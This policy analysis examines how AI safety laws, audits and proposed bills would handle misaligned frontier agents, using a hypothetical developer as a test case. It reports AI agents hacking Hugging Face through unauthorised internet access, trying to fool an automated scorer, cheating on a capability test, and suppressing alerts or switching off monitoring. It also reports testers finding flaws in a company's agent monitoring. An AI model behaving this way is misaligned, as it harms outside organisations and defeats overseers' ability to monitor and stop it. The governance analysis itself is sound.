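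Both methods are defensible, because one measures what the model can do honestly and the other measures what it can do by any means. But if a law required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, whether it covered Sol would depend on the choice of method, which most legislators would never hear about. Such a law would have to specify the scoring rule in advance. For a duty concerned with misaligned action, the cheating itself may matter more than either estimate.

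Tests of behavior are no easier to interpret. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results can vary for more reasons when testing whole systems or groups of agents than when testing a single model, and says, "It's a mess." In 2024, TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported a similar warning from METR's founder, Beth Barnes, when lawmakers were already planning to rely on tests that did not yet exist.

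These problems mostly affect attempts to prove that a model is safe. A single test in which a model attacks an outsider shows that this can happen, whatever the rate elsewhere. Testers can also try to defeat the safeguards directly, without knowing what the model would do of its own accord. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research did this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

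### What an auditor needs to see

Until recently, outside testers often received only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught failures like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. They also miss much of what matters about a company's precautions, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm. For example, an auditor with only a copy of Marlpit's model wouldn't learn that nobody watches the agents at night.

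Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need the expertise to notice when an evaluation has gone wrong, for instance because a model is pretending to be aligned, and shouldn't own shares in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's list also includes access to information about how the company trained its models and how the safeguards work, and freedom to publish. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need enough resources and that their findings must influence the company's decisions. Otherwise, Marlpit could give an auditor every document it has and then ignore the report.

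Deeper access seems to produce firmer conclusions. In early 2026, METR reviewed the risk of agents acting without authority at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), it says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access allowed it to state a limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier work. It also considers periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising for assessing misalignment than a review of one model at release. That view fits the record of 2026, when most known failures occurred in training, testing or internal use.

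Few people can check whether safeguards are adequate. Barnes says METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A law that required a deep review of every developer several times a year could require more competent reviewers than there are, and the developers are competing to hire the same people.

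### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers currently choose their own reviewers. According to CalMatters, METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who worked on California's new auditor laws, has heard the same from evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), she asks what evaluators avoid saying to be let back in.

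METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, so its case shows how needing access to companies can affect an evaluator even without fees. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that its need for strong relationships with companies influenced the design of its four-company review. For example, it let companies withdraw silently. It also removed some interesting supporting details without noting this in the text, after judging that they weren't relevant enough to its conclusions about risk.

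METR does accept free use of developers' models, as it did when investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* points out that the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A related model might share the failings they were looking for. An auditor would do better to use another developer's model for at least part of the analysis.

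Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, compares the arrangement with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) reports that Anthropic supports a version of this in which California would manage a common fund.

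A common fund would remove the fee but not the soft pressure, which METR faces even though it charges nothing. As long as Marlpit chooses its reviewers, it can favour whoever was most lenient last time. Having officials assign auditors, an idea a California panel raised in November, would address this more directly. The auditor would also need a legal right to the records, because otherwise Marlpit could admit her and show her very little.

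### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it. The two companies have since announced different arrangements. The main terms below come from Infobae and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic, and from UA.News and thezvi for OpenAI.

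| | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Some material, for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
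| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes |

METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. This is useful because readers at least learn when to be suspicious. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

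Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work.

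Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Thezvi welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. That is correct on the published terms, because an employee wouldn't need permission to talk to a colleague.

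The limits on assessors' conversations with staff could matter more than they seem to. During the Hugging Face affair, people inside OpenAI knew about the agents' message board and their internet access weeks before the break-in. An assessor who could talk freely to those staff might have heard about both in casual conversation, while one who had to name the right person first might never have thought to ask.

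Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three staff in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets from rivals, but a law could protect those secrets and still let staff speak to an accredited auditor, by forbidding the auditor to pass them on.

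### How outside findings compare with developers' own

Outside reviewers sometimes agree with a developer's assessment of its own risks. In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as very low. METR agreed with that rating but disagreed with parts of the argument for it.

Results since then have been less favorable to developers. AISI's results for Astra and Mythos 5 were worse than the developers' own assessments had suggested, and METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that the company had missed. AISI doesn't need OpenAI's money, but it needs the company's cooperation to test a model before release.

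There are too few comparisons to calculate how often developers underrate their risks, and reviewers look where they expect trouble. But the disagreements suggest that outsiders are useful largely because they ask different questions. Marlpit's staff will test for the failures they have thought of, and another team working for the same managers would probably think of similar ones.

An outside review can also reveal facts that no rating would contain. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI to develop AI. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*. METR also reported that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models in six months. A regulator concerned with internal deployment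 would want to know both. Anthropic shared more than it had first agreed to, but it also redacted parts of the published report, and the redactions were apparently extensive.

Public reports can be much less detailed than private ones. OpenAI received the full 61-page report on its monitoring, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of weak monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it. A regulator could receive the full report without that risk, but a voluntary arrangement doesn't guarantee that it would.

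### What an imperfect check can catch

The best argument for mandatory audits, despite these weaknesses, is that gross neglect is much easier to find than a rare failure. If Marlpit's monitoring software missed a tenth of its agents, an auditor who checked 29 agents at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one without monitoring. She wouldn't need 300,000 runs or have to worry that the model might recognise the test, because she would be checking Marlpit's systems rather than the model's behaviour.

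Most of the failures at OpenAI before July were of this kind. A competent visitor who asked for a list of monitored runs and a shutdown drill would very likely have discovered within a day that monitoring had gaps and that there was no company-wide off-switch. She would not have needed to predict that the agents would attack Hugging Face.

A limited audit can do harm if people overestimate what it shows. Marlpit might pass its inspection, advertise the result, and give its agents wider permissions because of it. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test their models only to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that legal requirements also encourage organisations to do the minimum, and can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

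Both are probably right about different companies, and the wording of the audit report could reduce the danger. An auditor can truthfully write that staff halted all two thousand agents in four minutes, or that 29 out of 29 agents had working monitors. The law shouldn't require her to write that the model is safe, because she can't truthfully say so.

Even this modest kind of audit fails if the developer picks the sample. The figure of 29 holds only if the auditor chooses at random from a complete list of running agents, which only Marlpit has. If Marlpit supplied 29 agents that it chose itself, all of them would presumably have monitors. The auditor therefore needs access to the company's full records, but an auditor who is there by invitation can only ask for them.

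## What laws in force require

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a risk plan and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, which would have required both safeguards and audits. New York and Illinois have adopted much the same approach as SB 53. The European Union also requires developers to reduce the risks, though its rules mostly apply to models that reach the market.

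### The bill California rejected

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Before training began, they would also have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This requirement covered only the copies under the developer's control, so the bill wouldn't have banned publishing a model's weights.

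The vetoed bill's duty of reasonable care might not have covered OpenAI's July test. That duty began when a developer used a model for something other than training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI would have called the test an evaluation. But the bill's shutdown requirement applied from the start of training. In August 2026, two years after the bill, OpenAI still had no company-wide tool for halting every run of a test.

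Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that people called the bill everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and that some of the disagreement came from false accounts of its text.

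Newsom's first reason can't have been decisive on its own, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections.

### What SB 53 makes a developer write down

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Some of its duties apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

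Two of these subjects directly concern misaligned agents. Marlpit has to explain how it reviews its precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". SB 53 therefore covers Marlpit's two months of internal work, which many older laws would not cover.

The law sets no minimum for what a developer promises in its framework. Marlpit could write that an engineer reads the logs each morning, and that would be enough. If it promised more, it would have to keep the promise or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Live monitoring would cost Marlpit $4 million a year. If Marlpit promised it and then secretly dropped it, a single maximum penalty would equal only a quarter of the first year's saving, although a court might find several violations.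 Marlpit could also drop the promise legally by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. If a Marlpit agent broke into a hospital's network and did $10 million of damage, the harm would fall far below these thresholds.

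Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, Marlpit must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A separate rule forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith.

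SB 53 doesn't require any particular safeguard. The legislature wrote in the bill's opening findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law doesn't require a general level of care.

### Which incidents a developer has to report

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

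- Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit any of the first three, because there is no public report of a death, an injury or a billion-dollar loss. It may fit the fourth, because the agents tried to fool OpenAI's automated scorer, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But the state would have to show that this deception meant a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that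 the law did not cover the hack, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, considers this a mistake.

The interference with monitoring that OpenAI reported in October comes closer to the fourth category. Agents had been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. If they used deception to do it, the law may have required OpenAI to report it to the state.

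Even when an incident is reportable, SB 53 requires the developer to tell the state, not the victim. The law would not have obliged OpenAI to warn Hugging Face in May that agents were using its customers' credentials. The reporting deadline also depends on when a developer "discovers" an incident, a word the law does not define. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to define it themselves. Marlpit, which reads its logs once a day, could discover an incident much later than a rival with live monitoring and still report it on time.

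Employees could fill part of this gap, since SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, provided they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' objection that late amendments narrowed this group. The Marlpit engineer who reads the logs would probably qualify, but a colleague who came across the agents' message board by chance probably wouldn't. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that colleague if she reported a violation.

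### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have passed laws that closely follow it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

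Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, three days before the first recorded action in the Hugging Face attack. The state's emergency agency and attorney general will receive the full audit reports, and the public will see redacted summaries. Developers will also have to report incidents within 72 hours.

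The Illinois audits will test whether a developer follows its own framework, so Marlpit would pass if its engineer had read the logs each morning as promised. A good auditor might point out that nobody watches at night, but Marlpit would not have broken its plan. The audits and most of the other duties don't begin until January 2028. Developers will have replaced several generations of models by then, and Marlpit could finish its two months of internal work long before that date.

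### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Because developers must mitigate these risks, they must have safeguards, but they can choose which ones.

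The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

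A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply some other way. The Code makes loss of control one of four risks every signatory must assess, and defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signatories must consider a model's tendencies, such as deception, as well as its abilities. They must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and, before putting a model on the market, explain to the Commission why it is within that limit.

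The Code's reporting rules suit the events of 2026 much better than California's do. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if no one was hurt.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, which weakens the European rules. The Code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the Act's duties for that model might never have begun. A company could also argue that a model it uses only for its own research isn't on the market. Europe has the strongest duty on paper, but it applies least clearly to research, testing and development, where most of the known failures happened.

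China appears to have no binding equivalent. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of some services to complete security assessments and register their algorithms, but they mostly concern the content that models produce for the public. They don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they wouldn't cover a break-in during an internal test. A government-backed governance framework from 2025 discusses AI escaping human control, but it is only guidance.

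| Law | Status | Does it require a safeguard? | Does it require a plan? | Does it require disclosure or reports? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, reasonable care and a shutdown capability | Yes | Yes | Annual audit |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Yes, and the developer must follow it | Yes, incidents within 15 days | None required |
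| New York RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | No | Yes, and the developer must follow it | Yes, incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly from January 2028 | No | Yes, and the developer must follow it | Yes, incidents within 72 hours | Annual audit against the plan |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, but the developer chooses it | Only through the voluntary Code | Yes | The Commission may evaluate models |
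| China's 2023 measures | In force | Mainly for content | No | Yes, for some public services | Official security assessment |

### SB 53's first year

SB 53's first year has produced little public evidence of how well the law works. Some companies have written documents for it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, applies the company's risk processes to internal use only "in some cases". One would expect such limited promises under a law that lets developers write their own plans.

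The state was slow to set up its official system for reporting incidents. Early in the year, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released it, Mondaq noted, and gave companies contact details to use in the meantime. The office keeps the reports and the summaries of internal risk confidential, and its first annual account, which will contain only anonymous totals, is due on 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported. The state hasn't announced any penalties under SB 53.

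Critics argue that the law relies too heavily on what companies report about themselves. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model, inspect a company or send in an auditor. A framework has to describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but Marlpit could truthfully write that it seldom uses any. SB 1047, the earlier bill, included audits, but Wiener left them out of SB 53. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. In February Wiener said that it was too soon to judge the law and that audit requirements could return under California's next governor.

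Defenders reply that the legislature designed SB 53 to produce evidence first. The Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, makes the fullest version of this argument in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). The report points out that AI companies hold most of the technical knowledge and that premature rules could entrench policies that don't work. A state that first collects frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports can write better rules later. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but says California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

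Several contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group at OpenAI. These moves don't make the argument wrong, and the report openly describes what the law lacks.

The record of 2026 is harder for the defenders to answer. Most of what the public knows about the year's worst failures came from a victim's announcement, from journalists, or from companies that published more than SB 53 required. According to the complaint quoted in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the attorney general's office but had publicly reported only 27. A law meant to gather evidence should at least have required a report on the rest. Collecting evidence first can still be right, but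 it needs a much lower reporting threshold than 50 casualties or $1 billion.

### California's laws on auditors

In 2026 California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, about who assesses AI models and how. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state would recognise as fit to do the assessments. AB 1405 concerns auditors' conduct. The version lawmakers considered in 2025 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, set rules on conflicts of interest and gave the public a way to report misconduct.

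These measures address part of the problem with auditors who depend on the companies they assess. If Marlpit's auditor overlooked the missing night watch because she hoped for more work, someone could complain to the agency. But in 2025 neither bill required companies to hire an auditor. Illinois has required audits before setting up much of a profession to do them, while California began with the profession. A state would need both the requirement and the profession, along with a legal right for auditors to see the company's records. A California panel took up some of these gaps in November.

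An early draft of SB 813 would have given developers some protection from injury lawsuits if a recognised body had certified their models. This would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but it could also have given them less reason to take precautions the certifier didn't require. That risk would be greatest if a developer such as Marlpit could pick the most lenient certifier.

### California's suit against OpenAI

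California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. It was the first such suit by a state, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A nonprofit law group had already sued over the same attack, arguing that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law", Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports.

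Both of Bonta's claims rest on laws much older than SB 53. He can still use those laws because SB 53 states that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that it owed the public only what SB 53 required.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under this law, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead people, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is probably the easier claim to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI said with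 what it did. OpenAI could answer that the statements were too general to mislead anyone, or that it believed them.

The state also complains that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. To call that unlawful, the state would have to identify a law that OpenAI itself broke. Laws against hacking generally apply to people who knowingly gain access, and OpenAI says it did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. But staff had known since May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The court may therefore have to decide how much a company must know about its agents before it is responsible for what they do.

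The second claim is public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state stop activities that harm a community or a considerable number of people. The state must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's rights. It argues that the risks careless testing creates for companies, public bodies and anyone online outweigh the tests' value to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). This weighing resembles the test for reasonable care, but the court would do it after the event.

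Nuisance is harder to prove because the agents harmed fairly few organisations. Bonta argues that a future loss of control could endanger any service that uses a computer or the internet. California courts have interpreted nuisance broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing it was dangerous. But that paint was still on the walls of many houses, whereas OpenAI's July test is over and the company has changed its safeguards. The state will need to persuade the court that the danger continues.

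Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to develop and test its models safely. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

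The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control, each of the two OpenAI entities the state has named would owe $200,000. If it instead counted a million Californians who saw a misleading statement, each entity could owe up to $2.5 billion.

OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out, but says it will keep working with the attorney general's office. When it received a subpoena in the autumn, the company said it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected. Bonta disputes how helpful OpenAI has been, and the complaint says it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

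The suit weakens one argument for a new duty, which is that a developer can currently let its agents attack strangers without breaking any law. If the state wins, every developer in California will know that careless testing can lead to a court order. But a win could take years, and the ruling might depend on OpenAI's particular promises. A company that had said nothing about safety would be much harder to sue for misleading people. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to publish a framework, which the state can compare with their conduct.

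Relying on general laws also discourages candour. The complaint cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back almost a decade, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. These are fair evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, but using them gives other companies a reason to study such risks less. Ramakrishnan identified this drawback of lawsuits. If companies had a specific duty to test for misaligned behaviour and report the results, they could not choose to avoid that research.

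Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the state has a financial interest in the AI industry. Investment in AI helped turn the state's multi-billion-dollar deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times. Attorney General Rob Bonta has still sued the best-known AI company in the state, but a successor might be more cautious.

Any court order would apply only to OpenAI. Even if the judge required OpenAI to monitor every agent and keep a working off-switch, Marlpit could keep checking its own logs once a day until it had an incident of its own.

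## What proposed laws would add

American state laws on frontier AI let developers choose most of their own safeguards and give no official the power to halt a dangerous model. Each of the main proposals of 2026 would change at least one of these. Two are House bills. The others are an unpublished Senate draft, a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, and a set of recommendations for California.

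| Proposal | Who is covered | Required safeguards | What triggers a halt | Who can order it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning $500 million a year from very large systems they offer to others | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down the system | An incident that has already happened, outside testing | Homeland Security secretary | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
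| FRONTIER Act | Developers that train a model with over 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger ones | A risk plan that meets federal minimums, and outside assessment of the biggest developers | Imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order, with prison for wilful violations |
| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Design aimed at preventing catastrophe | A model that the government judges unsafe | Federal government | No text yet |
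| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Tests, a safety plan and outside evaluation | Near-term risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not public |
| California's recommendations | Major developers | State standards and a proven ability to shut down | Imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | State officials | For the legislature to set |

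### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop its system from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

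The department could order such steps once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. The other kinds have no minimum harm and include interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding an action from monitors, and pursuing a goal the developer never intended. A model that hid a trivial error from a monitor would qualify, though the department's response would have to be proportionate. But officials couldn't act on even a serious danger until it had produced an incident.

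The company would carry out the order and officials would check afterwards, as Anadolu Agency explained. Officials would have no switch of their own, despite the bill's name.

This bill covers only developers that have sold access to a large model. If Marlpit had not yet done so, it would have no obligations under the bill during its two months of internal work, however dangerous its agents were.

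### The FRONTIER Act

The other bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report serious incidents, whatever its revenue. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a risk plan, follow it and pay for an annual audit. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

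That last duty goes beyond the Illinois audits, which only test whether a developer follows its own plan. But the bill's standard of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Marlpit's model is expected to bring $20 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below 2%. A standard of reasonable care would be stricter, because it would require further precautions that are worth their cost. Marlpit could meet the FRONTIER Act's standard without taking a $50,000 precaution that would halve the remaining risk.

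The outside body would recommend corrections and tell officials whether the developer's response was good enough. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to make those corrections, but a new under secretary of commerce would write rules on when they are mandatory.

The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover Marlpit's internal work, modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its output. But the bill doesn't explicitly require developers to have a working off-switch, and an order to halt two thousand agents would have little effect if nobody could carry it out. The two House bills would work better together than separately.

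The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but the bill text has not been published. The main change is that stricter state laws would remain in force. The revision would also broaden incident reporting and add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

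### The Senate, Anthropic and California

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the commerce committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) are negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care. It would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Requiring a goal is less demanding than requiring a result, since Marlpit could sincerely have the goal and still read its logs only once a day. The government could block the release of certain models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators have not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

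Anthropic's draft bill would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, these developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger. The department would then need an order from a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

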